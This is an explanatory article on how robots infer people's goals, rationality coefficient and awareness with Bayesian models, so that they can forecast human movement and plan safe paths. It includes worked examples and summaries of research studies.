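# How robots infer human rationality and characteristics to move safely near people

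## The problem of moving safely around people who are hard to predict

Human-aware motion planning is the part of robotics that deals with moving machines through spaces they share with people. To choose a path, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, a car at a junction or a drone in a room needs to forecast where nearby people will be in a few seconds. A camera can measure a person's position and speed, but it cannot measure much of what determines her path, including her destination, whether she has noticed the robot, and how closely she will keep to the route a designer expected. Roboticists call such quantities hidden states. One line of research, about twenty years old, estimates them from the way a person moves, and widens or narrows the robot's forecasts and safety margins to match.

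### A drone, a walker and a spill

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) illustrates most of the problem with a simple example. A quadcopter has to cross a room 3.66 metres square and 2 metres high while a person walks towards a place on the drone's map, such as a door. She would normally go straight there, but she swerves to avoid coffee on the floor that the map does not show.

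The state is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment, here two floor coordinates for the walker and three position coordinates for the drone. An action is what the walker or the drone does next. The walker picks a heading and either walks at about 1 metre per second or stands still, while the drone picks a velocity of up to 0.25 metres per second along each axis. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. For the walker, the rule simply adds one step to the old position. A real drone has to tilt before it can accelerate, so planners usually work with simplified dynamics and leave a margin for the error.

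The keep-out set contains the combinations of drone and walker positions that must never occur. Here it includes every position outside the room and every case in which the drone is inside a 0.3-metre square centred on the walker. The square applies at any height, so flying over her head does not count as avoiding her. A spot inside the room is dangerous only when it falls within the square around her.

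A plan is a sequence of future actions. The drone searches for a short, quick plan that stays out of the keep-out set. Because the walker's future position is uncertain, the safety requirement has to be a limit on the probability of collision, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1%.

The drone carries out only the beginning of its plan, then measures again and computes a new plan from everyone's current position. This is called replanning, or receding-horizon control, and it can make up for a surprisingly bad model of the person. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes an online study in which 234 participants solved route puzzles together with a simulated robot. One version of the robot computed a joint plan at the start and stuck to its share. Another recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target, and teams with that version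 finished significantly faster, even though it wrongly modelled the person as a perfect collaborator. However, a wrong forecast in these puzzles only wastes a few seconds, because the simulated robot cannot hit anyone.

### Guarding against everything

The most cautious response to an unpredictable person is to stay clear of everywhere she could physically reach, without predicting her movements. In the drone scene, a person walking at 1 metre per second from the middle of the room can reach any corner in about 2.6 seconds. In that time the drone moves about 0.65 metres along an axis, and it needs nearly 15 seconds to cross the room. So no plan longer than 2.6 seconds is safe against everything she might do. Hovering is not safe either, because she could walk into the drone. Because the worst-case requirement has no solution, safety monitors that use backward reachable tubes (the states from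 which a robot cannot guarantee avoiding a collision) depend heavily on which human actions they guard against.

Forecasts that assign probabilities can also leave a robot stuck if they are wide enough. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) explains that once a robot's surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, its planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists. Part of the cause is what Trautman calls an uncertainty explosion. A simple forecasting model treats each person as moving at a constant velocity apart from random accelerations, so uncertainty grows with each step into the future until the possible positions of a few people cover the floor.

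Trautman argues that better forecasts are not enough for a robot moving through a crowd. Even if the robot knew everyone's future path exactly, the cost of its own best path would depend only on the gaps between those fixed paths. As more people fill the same floor, the gaps close and the cost rises without limit. The problem can arise with only a few people. Friends walking shoulder to shoulder would part to let someone through, but a forecast that leaves out their response to the robot shows no gap.

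Trautman's solution was to predict the paths of the people and the robot jointly, so that each path adjusts to the others. The joint model starts from the assumption that people will give way, but evidence that a particular person is not yielding gradually outweighs it. Simply assuming that everyone gives way would produce what the thesis calls "an obnoxious robot", and possibly a dangerous one. Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy hours. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which, at close to one person per square metre, performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely.

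The problem still motivates two recent crowd-navigation methods, *TASC* (2026) and *HiCrowd* (2026). *HiCrowd* has the robot follow a stream of people already moving in the right direction. Autonomous cars face a similar problem, and Dragan notes that treating other drivers as obstacles leaves a car unable to merge on a highway or stuck at a four-way stop.

Newer evidence on how much room people make for a robot is less encouraging than the evidence from the dining hall. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people build block towers in a 3.5-metre-square workspace while a robot drove among them. Their analysis covers 80 participants, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. They scored each party's responsibility for avoiding collisions, with positive values for moving out of the way and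 negative values for moving into it. The robot averaged 0.03 towards people in Michigan and 0.18 in Toulouse. People averaged 0.02 towards the robot in Toulouse and −0.04 in Michigan, which means that people in Michigan, on average, moved slightly into the robot's way.

The result may not carry over to a corridor or a street, because these were busy people in a cramped space with a robot capped at 0.3 metres per second, and the Michigan robot was the smaller of the two. Still, it supports the assumption Fisac and colleagues made for their drone, that the walker does not react and the robot must do all the avoiding. That assumption is prudent with one person in a room, but it makes the robot freeze in a dense crowd.

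### Relying on one forecast

A planner can instead predict the person's most likely path and plan around it. This works very well if she walks straight to the door, but badly if she swerves around a spill. Replanning helps less than one might hope, because each new forecast starts from her new position but uses the same model, so it again predicts that she will head straight for the door. The drone keeps leaving room for her to turn back while she continues around the spill.

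Fisac and colleagues tested this in simulation by replaying 48 recorded walks by 16 people. In the spill scene, a drone whose forecast always stayed narrow held its course and came dangerously close to the person, while one whose forecast always stayed wide made large detours. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, so the experiment fits the assumption that people don't react to it, but it cannot show how a startled person would move.

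A forecast with a lower average error does not necessarily help either. Stratton and colleagues compared several forecasting methods by average displacement error, the mean distance between people's predicted and actual positions. Lower error was associated with lower productivity for the human–robot team. Their explanation is that forecasts with the same average error can be wrong in very different ways. For instance, a forecast that underestimates a person's speed can lead the robot to cross her path when there is no time to pass.

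### Belief and Bayes' rule

The alternative is to keep several explanations of the person's behaviour in play and shift weight between them as she moves. The weights are the robot's belief: the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible values of a hidden state. Bayes' rule updates them. Multiply the probability of each explanation by how likely that explanation made the action just observed, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

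$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{P(u \mid x, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u \mid x, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

Here θ is the hidden state, *b* the belief, *x* the person's current state and *u* the person's action. In practice, the robot measures two successive positions of the person and works out the action that connects them.

For example, a walker might be going to a door or a window, with even odds at the start. Each step has a 60% chance of being towards the door if she is going there, and a 20% chance if she is going to the window. Each step towards the door triples the odds that she is going there, so the first step makes them three to one.

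The forecast, or the probability distribution over her future positions, is then an average of the door and window forecasts, weighted by the belief. Suppose the drone's planned path goes through a gap on the way to the window. She has a 50% chance of being in the gap when the drone passes through if she is going to the window, and no chance if she is going to the door.

| Steps seen towards the door | Belief in door | Belief in window | Forecast chance of collision in the gap |
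|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

After the second step, the drone assigns a 90% probability to the door, but it still has to wait because the 1% limit also applies to the unlikely case. The gap opens after the fourth step.

Current systems use this scheme largely unchanged. In *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026), a robot intercepts a moving target in a crowd. For each person, it starts by treating every goal on a finite list as equally likely, then raises the probability of the goals that better explain the person's observed movement.

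Bayes' rule only compares the explanations on the robot's list with each other, so it can't register that all of them are poor unless the list includes an entry for that. The coffee spill is an example. Suppose the walker has taken two steps towards the door, and the robot is 90% sure that she wants the door. She then steps sharply sideways, which has a 2% chance if she wants the door and a 1% chance if she wants the window. The robot's belief in the door rises to about 95%, even though her step was very unlikely under both explanations.

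### Where the idea came from

The idea of inferring goals from movement came from cognitive science, where researchers were studying how people understand each other. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Observers readily think of reasons, such as that she has finished an errand or changed her mind. Baker and colleagues propose that observers do this by inverse planning, which starts with a model of how people choose actions to reach a goal and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the actions to the probable goal. The same researchers had set out an earlier version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*.

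In the 2007 paper's first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of an agent moving among three marked goals and judged which goal it was pursuing. A model with one fixed goal, which treated every detour as noise, correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 at best. A model in which the goal could change along the way reached 0.98. In a second experiment, 16 other people saw a whole path and judged the agent's goal at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.60 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. Both experiments measured people's judgments of animated agents, so they are good evidence about how people interpret movement but weaker evidence about how people themselves move, which is what a robot needs to predict.

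Roboticists took up the idea soon afterwards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used driving data to infer destinations and routes from partial trajectories. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the approach to people on foot. Its model assumes that pedestrians head efficiently for a destination and learns from past behaviour what they tend to avoid, so its forecasts can carry over to a rearranged room or a new building. The robot used these forecasts to choose paths that balanced its travel time against the disruption it caused.

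Models that predict human movement have to allow for people who stray from the best route. Baker and colleagues used a noisily rational model, in which better actions are more probable and the rationality coefficient, β, sets how much more probable they are. They described β as covering deviations "for unexplained reasons" and tried several fixed values. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues treated β as another hidden state, which the robot estimates on the spot as a measure of how well its model fits this person at this moment. When a person moves in a way the model didn't expect, such as sidestepping a spill, low values of β become more probable and the forecast spreads out.

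### From an observed step to the robot's move

With this method, the robot repeatedly updates its belief from an observed action, uses that belief to forecast the person's movement, turns the forecast into a constraint on its own path, and picks an action that satisfies the constraint. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran the full method on a wheeled robot among up to five people. A fixed camera tracked the people 30 times a second. For each person, the software updated a belief over every combination of 21 possible goals and five values of β, then sampled 8,192 possible futures over the next three seconds. The path planner heavily penalized any point where the chance of collision reached 10%, and it searched for a new path ten times a second.

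Errors at any stage carry through to later stages. At first, the forecasts covered most of the free floor, which made the robot too cautious, a milder form of the freezing problem. The team fixed this by making the forecast treat fast movement as very unlikely for anyone the camera detected as standing still. They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to inaccurate tracking and to people who did not move as the model assumed.

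## How a robot estimates rationality from observed movement

The robot used by Lu and colleagues kept a belief about each person's destination and rationality coefficient, β. To update that belief, the robot needs a probability for every action the person could have taken, given each combination of destination and β on its list. The noisily rational model gives all of these probabilities with one formula.

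### The noisily rational model

$$P(u \mid x;\, \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';\theta)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person in state *x* takes action *u*. θ is any other information about her that the model requires, usually her destination. The action value, *Q*, measures how good the action is for her, including its later consequences, and β sets how strongly her choices favour actions with high values. The sum in the denominator runs over every action *u′* available to her, so the probabilities add up to one.

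Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another makes the role of β clearer. The sums cancel and leave

$$\frac{P(u_1)}{P(u_2)} = e^{\beta (Q_1 - Q_2)}$$

so the odds between two actions depend only on β times the difference in their values. If *Q* counts metres walked, every extra metre divides an action's odds by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 10.

At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the person's goal, so her movements carry no information about where she is going. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability moves to the best action, or splits evenly between actions that tie for best. If a robot assumed infinite β, a single step that was not the best for any goal would have probability zero under every goal, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. The model therefore needs some noise, even for people who walk very directly.

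The designer still has to choose *Q*. For their walker, Fisac and colleagues added the length of the step to the straight-line distance from its endpoint to her goal, and used the negative of that sum. This assumes that she may err now but will walk perfectly afterwards. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), which is about machines that learn what people want from their choices, uses a version in which later steps are as noisy as the first. *Q* then also depends on β, so the computer must recalculate it for each value of β.

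If the cost used to compute *Q* counts only distance, standing still scores exactly as well as a step straight towards the goal, because it adds no cost now but leaves the whole walk for later. A perfectly rational walker might therefore never leave. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) avoids this tie by giving its animated agents the same cost for staying put as for moving one square.

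### A person ten metres from her goal

Suppose a person's goal is 10 metres straight ahead, and she can step 1 metre forwards, backwards, left or right. *Q* is minus the total distance she will walk. A forward step gives −10, because she walks 1 metre now and 9 later. A sideways step leaves her √101 metres away, or about 10.05, so *Q* is about −11.05. A backward step gives −12. For three values of β, the formula gives the following probabilities.

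| Action | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight step | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.9999 |
| Step to the left | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.00003 |
| Step to the right | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.00003 |
| Step back | 0.23 | 0.07 | almost 0 |

The person with β = 0.1 moves almost at random. With β = 1 she usually makes progress but wanders a lot, and with β = 10 she almost never leaves the line.

The robot starts with equal belief in the three values and applies Bayes' rule to each step it sees. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation holds the action values fixed, as though she were always 10 metres away.

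| What the robot has seen | Belief in β = 0.1 | Belief in β = 1 | Belief in β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One sideways step | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.00006 |
| Ten straight steps | 0.000003 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Ten straight steps, then one sideways | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

In the last row, a single sideways step moved 94% of the belief to β = 1, after ten straight steps had built up a belief of more than 99% in β = 10. A straight step is only 1.8 times as probable under β = 10 as under β = 1, so ten of them are about 430 times as probable under β = 10. A sideways step is about 6,900 times as probable under β = 1. The robot therefore loses confidence in β = 10 much faster than it gains it, which is the safer way round.

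The robot's forecast changes with its belief. Before the sideways step, the robot put the probability that her next step would be straight at 0.999. Afterwards it put it at 0.57, with most of the remaining probability on steps to the left and right. At the coffee spill, the robot's list of explanations had not included low values of β.

A robot takes longer to detect milder swerves. Suppose the person can move in eight directions instead of four, so that she can also step diagonally. A diagonal step towards the goal adds only 0.32 metres to her walk, compared with 1.05 for a sideways step. After ten straight steps, it takes two sideways steps to make β = 1 more probable than β = 10, or eight diagonal ones.

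With twelve directions, a step 30 degrees off the line has a probability of 0.156 under β = 10 and 0.158 under β = 1, so the robot learns almost nothing from it about which value is right. But someone who keeps veering by 30 degrees moves half a metre sideways for every metre she walks. A robot can therefore keep a narrow forecast while a person steadily drifts out of it.

The change from four directions to eight also alters the response to the sharp swerve. With four directions, one sideways step overturns the belief. With eight, the same ten straight steps favour β = 10 by about 190,000 to one, and the belief in it is still 98% after the first sideways step. The person moves identically in both cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on the designer's list of possible actions, and the formula does not determine which list is correct.

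### From tracked positions to a belief over β

The robot has to infer each action from two successive measured positions. This works only if positions alone determine the action, a condition control engineers call differential flatness. The simple walking model meets this condition, though Lu and colleagues point out that earlier papers relied on it without saying so.

Measurement errors directly affect the estimate of β. A person walking at 1 metre per second moves about 3.3 centimetres between frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera. If the tracker misplaces her by 2 centimetres to one side in the second frame, she appears to have turned by 31 degrees. The robot cannot distinguish tracking errors from actual wandering, and both lower the estimate. Comparing positions further apart in time reduces the problem but slows the robot's response.

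β can be any number from zero upwards, but updating a belief over a continuous range many times a second takes a lot of computation. Fisac and colleagues therefore kept about ten values, spaced logarithmically so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before. This puts more of the values at the low end, where changes in β affect the predicted movement most. In the example above, raising β from 0.1 to 1 changes the walking from aimless to mostly purposeful, yet ten evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 10 would include only one below 1. Raising β above 10 changes almost nothing, because the straight step already has nearly all the probability.

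Updating the belief repeatedly multiplies it by small numbers, which can make it too small for a computer to represent. In the example, each straight step shrinks the belief in β = 0.1 to about 28% of its previous size relative to β = 10. In the single-precision arithmetic common on graphics chips, that belief would round to zero within about 80 straight steps and could never recover, because Bayes' rule only multiplies it. Lu and colleagues store the logarithms of the beliefs instead, which turns the multiplications into additions and keeps very small values usable.

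### Letting old evidence fade

Even with exact arithmetic, a belief can get stuck after many consistent observations. Suppose the person in the four-direction example takes a hundred straight steps instead of ten. The odds in favour of β = 10 over β = 1 are then more than 10²⁶ to one, and it would take seven sideways steps in a row to reverse them. That confidence would be justified if β never changed. But a person who has walked straight for a minute can still come upon a spill, and the robot should not need seven steps to react.

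Fisac and colleagues therefore use a hidden Markov model, which allows a hidden state to change over time. Between observations, the robot moves its belief slightly towards an even spread over all the values, so old observations gradually have less influence.

For instance, the robot could keep 97% of its belief after each step and divide the other 3% equally among the three values of β. If the person keeps walking straight, the belief in β = 10 settles at about 0.96 before each new step, and the belief in each of the other two values never falls below 0.01. One sideways step now lowers the belief in β = 10 to 0.004 and leaves the rest divided almost evenly between β = 0.1 and β = 1. The robot then needs to see six straight steps before its belief in β = 10 is above one half again.

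A faster fade makes the robot quicker to notice a change, but also quicker to react to a stumble or a tracking error. It also keeps the forecast wider than a long, uneventful walk would justify. The fade rate has to match the camera's frame rate. With no new evidence, a 3% fade takes 23 seconds to halve the distance between the current belief and an even one if it is applied once per second, but less than one second if it is applied 30 times per second.

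People seem to do something similar when they judge where someone is going. In experiments by Baker and colleagues, the model that best matched people's judgments included a chance that the agent changes its goal after each action. If this chance is zero, all past actions count about equally, and if it is one, only the latest action counts. A chance of 0.25 fitted people's running judgments best.

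The model that considered only the latest action did nearly as well overall, but it failed in some cases where earlier movements mattered. When an agent had walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people rated one goal almost twice as likely as another, because an agent heading for the second would have taken the gap. The agent's most recent steps pointed equally toward both goals, so the model rated them about equally likely. A robot that discards earlier observations too quickly loses this kind of evidence.

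### Estimating the destination at the same time

So far the robot has known where the person was going. When it doesn't, a sideways step could mean that she strayed on the way to the expected goal or that she is walking directly to a different one. Fisac and colleagues handle this with a joint belief, which assigns a probability to each combination of destination and β value. The robot updates this belief as before, computing the probability of the observed action separately for each combination.

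Suppose a door is 10 metres ahead of the person and a window is 10 metres to her right. The robot starts with equal belief in all six combinations of two goals and three values of β. The person then takes one step to the right. If the robot had fixed β at 10, it would now be more than 99.99% sure that she is heading for the window. If it had fixed β at 1, it would be 74% sure. With a joint belief over goals and β, it is 81% sure.

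If her second step is forwards, towards the door, the two goals are equally likely again, and the robot assigns almost no probability to the pairs with β = 10, because neither goal makes both steps look efficient. The robot is now unsure where she is going and doesn't expect her to go there directly. A robot with β fixed at 10 would also be undecided between the goals, but it would predict that she will walk directly to one or the other.

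Ghosal and colleagues explain why fixing β too high is so damaging. When a person makes an imperfect choice, the probability of that choice under her true aim falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the robot favours another aim that makes the choice look perfect. If she chooses perfectly, her true aim remains among the best explanations at any β, and a low β only makes the robot less certain. In their simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side.

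That advice comes from experiments in which a program learned people's preferences in small grid worlds. For a robot moving near people, it applies better to safety than to efficiency, because a β that is too low widens the forecast of their movement and can make the robot freeze.

A joint belief also lets the robot attach different values of β to different destinations. For example, it may believe that the person is walking directly if she is going to the door, but dawdling if she is going to the window. Lu and colleagues therefore kept the full table of pairs instead of assuming that β and destination are independent. They also reset a person's table to equal values each time she left a goal, because her next trip may be unrelated to the last one.

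The table gets long when θ contains many quantities, or quantities such as walking speed that vary continuously. Fisac and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation. The robot keeps a single running estimate of θ, such as an average of the person's recent speed, and updates only its belief over β as though that estimate were exact. When the person changes pace, β drops until the speed estimate catches up. This is tolerable because the drop widens the forecast while the speed estimate is out of date. The robot can also use a sustained drop in β to decide when re-estimating θ is worth the computing time.

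Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, extended the method to several people by keeping a separate belief about each person. The forecasts ignore how people affect one another, because the number of possible interactions grows too fast to compute. Bajcsy and colleagues hypothesized that β would compensate for this omission. If two people step around each other, both leave their predicted paths, both estimates of β fall, and both forecasts spread out. However, the estimates fall only after the people have begun to move aside, so the robot gets no warning of an encounter that anyone watching could foresee.

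### A trait of the person or a grade for the model

Researchers disagree about what β measures. In cognitive science it usually describes the agent. Baker and colleagues call it the agent's level of determinism. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues call it efficiency and give every agent its own value, which their program learns over several trials. The benchmark tests whether a program rates the same behaviour as surprising that an infant would. After eight trials with an agent, the program has to judge whether a new trial is plausible. On the part that involves irrational agents, the program was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best of three neural networks trained for the task. Learning each agent's efficiency evidently helped, at least with cartoon figures that appeared repeatedly.

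Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model fits the person's behavior, and call it model confidence. The woman who walks around the spill is behaving sensibly, and she looks irrational only to a robot whose *Q* leaves out the spill.

If β is a trait of the agent rather than a measure of confidence in the model, it should stay roughly the same when a researcher changes some other part of the model. In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues fitted several models to the same 16 people's judgments of the same animations. The best value of β was 0.5 in the model with one fixed goal, 2.0 in the model where the goal could change, and 2.5 in the model where the agent could visit a subgoal on the way. This fourfold to fivefold difference must come from the models. The best value is low in the fixed-goal model because that model treats every detour as noise.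 The result strongly supports the model-confidence reading, though it concerns the β that observers attribute to an agent, not the noise in anyone's own movements.

Studies of people's own choices are partly consistent with β being a trait. For *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) had 548 people do five decision tasks online, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later. The parameters that best described each person in a given task, including those that play the role of β, were stable between sessions. Parameters that were supposed to measure the same thing in different tasks were generally unrelated, and the researchers found relationships only among the β-like ones.

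In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022), 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in a single session. The average of 1/β, which rises as choices get noisier, was 0.095 when people matched butterflies to flowers and 0.33 when they looked for a coin that switched between two boxes. People whose choices were noisier in one task tended to make noisier choices in another, but the correlation was much weaker than measurement error alone could explain.

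So each person probably has a stable tendency to choose more or less consistently, but it accounts for only part of the β that a researcher would estimate in a new situation. None of these tasks involved walking, which is probably no simpler.

How long a robot should keep its observations of a person depends on how β is interpreted. If β is a trait, the robot should keep collecting evidence about her and recognise her when she comes back, as the program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues does with its cartoon agents. If β measures how well the model predicts her, evidence from before she reaches the spill is of little use once she gets there, and old observations should count for less over time. Fisac and colleagues gradually reduce their weight, while Lu and colleagues discard them at each new goal. Forgetting seems better for a robot that meets a stranger for ten seconds in a corridor. A care robot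 that sees the same resident every day could reasonably do both, by starting each encounter with what it has learned about her and updating its belief from there.

Under either reading, the robot can't tell why β is low. In the four-direction example, three steps to the right produce the same belief over β as a step right, a step left and another step right, as long as the action values stay fixed. The first pattern looks like a deliberate detour and the second like staggering, and a person watching would predict very different next steps for each. The formula scores each step by its action value and ignores whether the steps form a pattern.

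### Why a value of β means nothing without its units

In the formula, β and *Q* appear only as a product. Multiply every action value by 100 and divide β by 100, and every probability stays the same:

$$\frac{\beta}{100} \times 100\,Q = \beta Q$$

However much behaviour a robot observes, it cannot distinguish a person who cares a great deal about short routes but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully, because the two can behave identically. If the designer fixes the scale of *Q*, the robot can estimate β on that scale. If the robot has to learn both β and *Q* from behaviour, it can only learn their product.

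For the walker, *Q* is in metres, so β is measured per metre. With β = 0.1 per metre, she moves almost at random. If the designer measures distance in centimetres but keeps the number 0.1, β becomes 0.1 per centimetre, or 10 per metre, and she takes the straight step more than 99.99% of the time.

The form of *Q* matters as much as its units. Fisac and colleagues used distance, with a low β of 0.05 and a high β of 10 in their drone tests. In a worked example, Lu and colleagues use β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 with a *Q* based on squared distance. As printed, their formula measures the distance to the goal from the person's current position, which is the same for every action and would cancel out, so they presumably meant her next position. If so, someone 10 metres from her goal with β = 0.1 takes the straight step with probability 0.78, compared with 0.28 when *Q* is plain distance. At 2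 metres, the probability drops to 0.36 with squared distance but stays at 0.28 with plain distance. Squaring the distance therefore makes the model predict more direct movement far from the goal than close to it, even though β is unchanged.

Even the length of a step changes what β means. If the robot in the main example looks at steps of 10 centimetres instead of 1 metre, each mistake is a tenth as large, and β = 10 gives the straight step a probability of 0.54, the same as β = 1 gave with 1-metre steps. A faster camera records shorter steps, so a team that installs one and keeps its old list of β values unintentionally makes the robot expect much more erratic people.

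Conventions also differ between papers. Some researchers, including Eckstein and colleagues, report 1/β. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) adapts the method to forecast how cars will accelerate, and it also uses β for its confidence coefficient but reverses the scale. An infinite β there makes every acceleration equally likely, as a β of zero does in the noisily rational model. A high-confidence setting copied from one program into the other would therefore produce low-confidence forecasts.

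Many papers on learning from human choices leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1 in whatever units *Q* has. Ghosal and colleagues tested a way to measure it. They gave people a known goal, which fixed *Q* in advance, and found the β that best explained their choices. In a study with seven users, they made one kind of task hard by adding slippery controls and kept another easy. Using the fitted β improved what the program learned from the hard task but made little difference on the easy one, where people chose almost perfectly.

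The method requires assigning people a known goal. A robot in a corridor cannot first ask passers-by to walk to a particular door, but its designers can do so in the building beforehand, using the same cameras, time step and *Q* as the robot. The resulting range of β values would be valid for that robot, and the designers would need to measure it again if any of the three changed.

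## Other characteristics a robot can infer, and how they change its forecast

When β falls, the robot's forecast spreads in every direction, because β measures how far a person departs from the expected behaviour but not why. If the robot can infer the reason, it can often shift its forecast instead of widening it. For example, someone who hasn't noticed the robot will probably keep walking straight, so the forecast should stay narrow and cross the robot's path.

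A robot can infer a characteristic in the same way it infers a destination. The designer adds a variable and specifies how each of its values changes the probabilities of the person's actions, and the robot applies Bayes' rule to the actions it sees. Many characteristics can be modeled this way. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (2020), a survey of driver models, separates what a driver is trying to do from the traits that affect how she does it, such as skill, preferences, attentiveness and reaction time.

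### A destination that changes on the way

In the example of the door and the window, the walker chose one goal and kept to it. After she took four steps towards the door, the robot gave the door a probability of 98.8%. If she then changed her mind, she would have to take five steps towards the window before the robot gave the window a higher probability than the door.

The hidden Markov model that gives less weight to old evidence about β also works for destinations. If the robot assumes a 5% chance that she switches goals before each step, it favours the window after three steps instead of five. But it can never be very sure that she is heading for the door. However long she walks towards the door, the probability it assigns to the window levels off at 2.6%, which puts the forecast chance of collision in the gap at 1.3%. This exceeds the drone's 1% limit, so the drone can no longer use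 the gap, which it could previously enter after four steps.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, tried to detect the switch itself. In their test, a person and a robot take turns doing the steps of a recipe, and the robot has to work out which of 30 recipes the person is making. It keeps up to three subsets of her past actions that each fit some recipe. If no subset fits any recipe after her latest action, the robot concludes that she has changed her mind. It then searches for earlier actions that still fit, first discarding those that few recipes share. For instance, fetching yogurt for a smoothie still counts if she is now making a parfait.

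The team simulated all 870 ways of switching from one recipe to another and compared their method with a hidden Markov filter. After a switch, the robot settled on the right recipe sooner with their method than with the filter, even when the simulated cook made a mistake on 10% of her steps. When the cook never switched, it settled at about the same point with either method. But the new method also chose robot actions that prompted the cook to reveal her recipe, while the filter relied only on observation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from detecting the switch.

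Ghose and colleagues suggest that a robot guiding a pedestrian through a city could use the same logic when she turns towards an unexpected café. A robot sharing a corridor with her could not use this version, because the method takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action and assumes that she waits her turn. The method also relies on actions that completely rule out some goals, as a turn into a side street can but a step around a spill can't.

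### Noticing the robot and giving way to it

Fisac and colleagues assumed that the walker never reacts to the drone, while Trautman started from the assumption that people make room. A robot can instead estimate which kind of person it has met. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, add a danger-awareness variable, *a*, which is either 0 or 1. Their model assumes that the person plans a few steps ahead to keep down the total of

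$$\text{distance to her goal} + \text{effort} + a\,k_1 e^{-k_2 d}$$

where *d* is her distance from the robot, and the designer sets the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂. The last term is a penalty that grows as she gets closer to the robot. When *a* is 0, the penalty disappears and she plans as though the robot were not there.

For each value of *a*, the robot computes the person's best action and gives it half the probability, instead of using the noisily rational model to assign probabilities. It spreads the other half evenly over all 25 velocities on its list, to cover random behaviour. The best action therefore has a probability of 52% and every other action 2%.

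If the two values of *a* predict different actions and the person takes one of them, the odds shift by a factor of 26. A robot that began with even odds is then 96% sure of the value that predicted her action. If both values predict the same action, or if she does something that neither predicts, the robot's belief does not change. The robot can therefore learn whether she is aware of it only when avoiding it would require her to change course or speed.

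Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested the method on a small wheeled robot whose path crossed a person's, with a 5% limit on collision probability. The robot distinguished a person who avoided it from one who didn't, and its forecast narrowed in both cases. The person who didn't avoid it hindered the robot more, because it had to do all the avoiding. The robot's squared distance from its goal, summed over the run, was 62% higher with that person. This measure reflects both delays and detours. The published results show only one encounter of each kind, which is enough to show that the method can work but not how often it misjudges people.

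An unconcerned person may not have seen the robot, or may have seen it and decided not to move. The forecast is the same in both cases, but a warning beep is useful only if the person hasn't seen the robot.

Someone can also be fully aware of a robot and still expect it to move out of the way. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues call the relevant characteristic adaptability, the probability that a person who disagrees with the robot about how to proceed will switch to the robot's way at the next step. The robot can infer it only when they disagree, because otherwise the person has nothing to adapt to.

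The robot considers five values of adaptability: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If it starts with equal belief in each, it expects a 50% chance that the person will give way. If she insists on her own way once, that chance drops to 25%, and if she insists again, to 17%. (This leaves out a small allowance for random actions.)

The team tested the model online by having participants and a simulated robot move a table through a door. The participant and the robot each chose a direction to turn the table, and it moved only if they agreed. Participants initially preferred the worse direction. When the robot estimated their adaptability and stopped insisting with stubborn people, 57% of participants switched to the robot's direction. Only 26% switched when the robot had instead learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Participants also trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always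 insisted, but they weren't significantly more satisfied with it.

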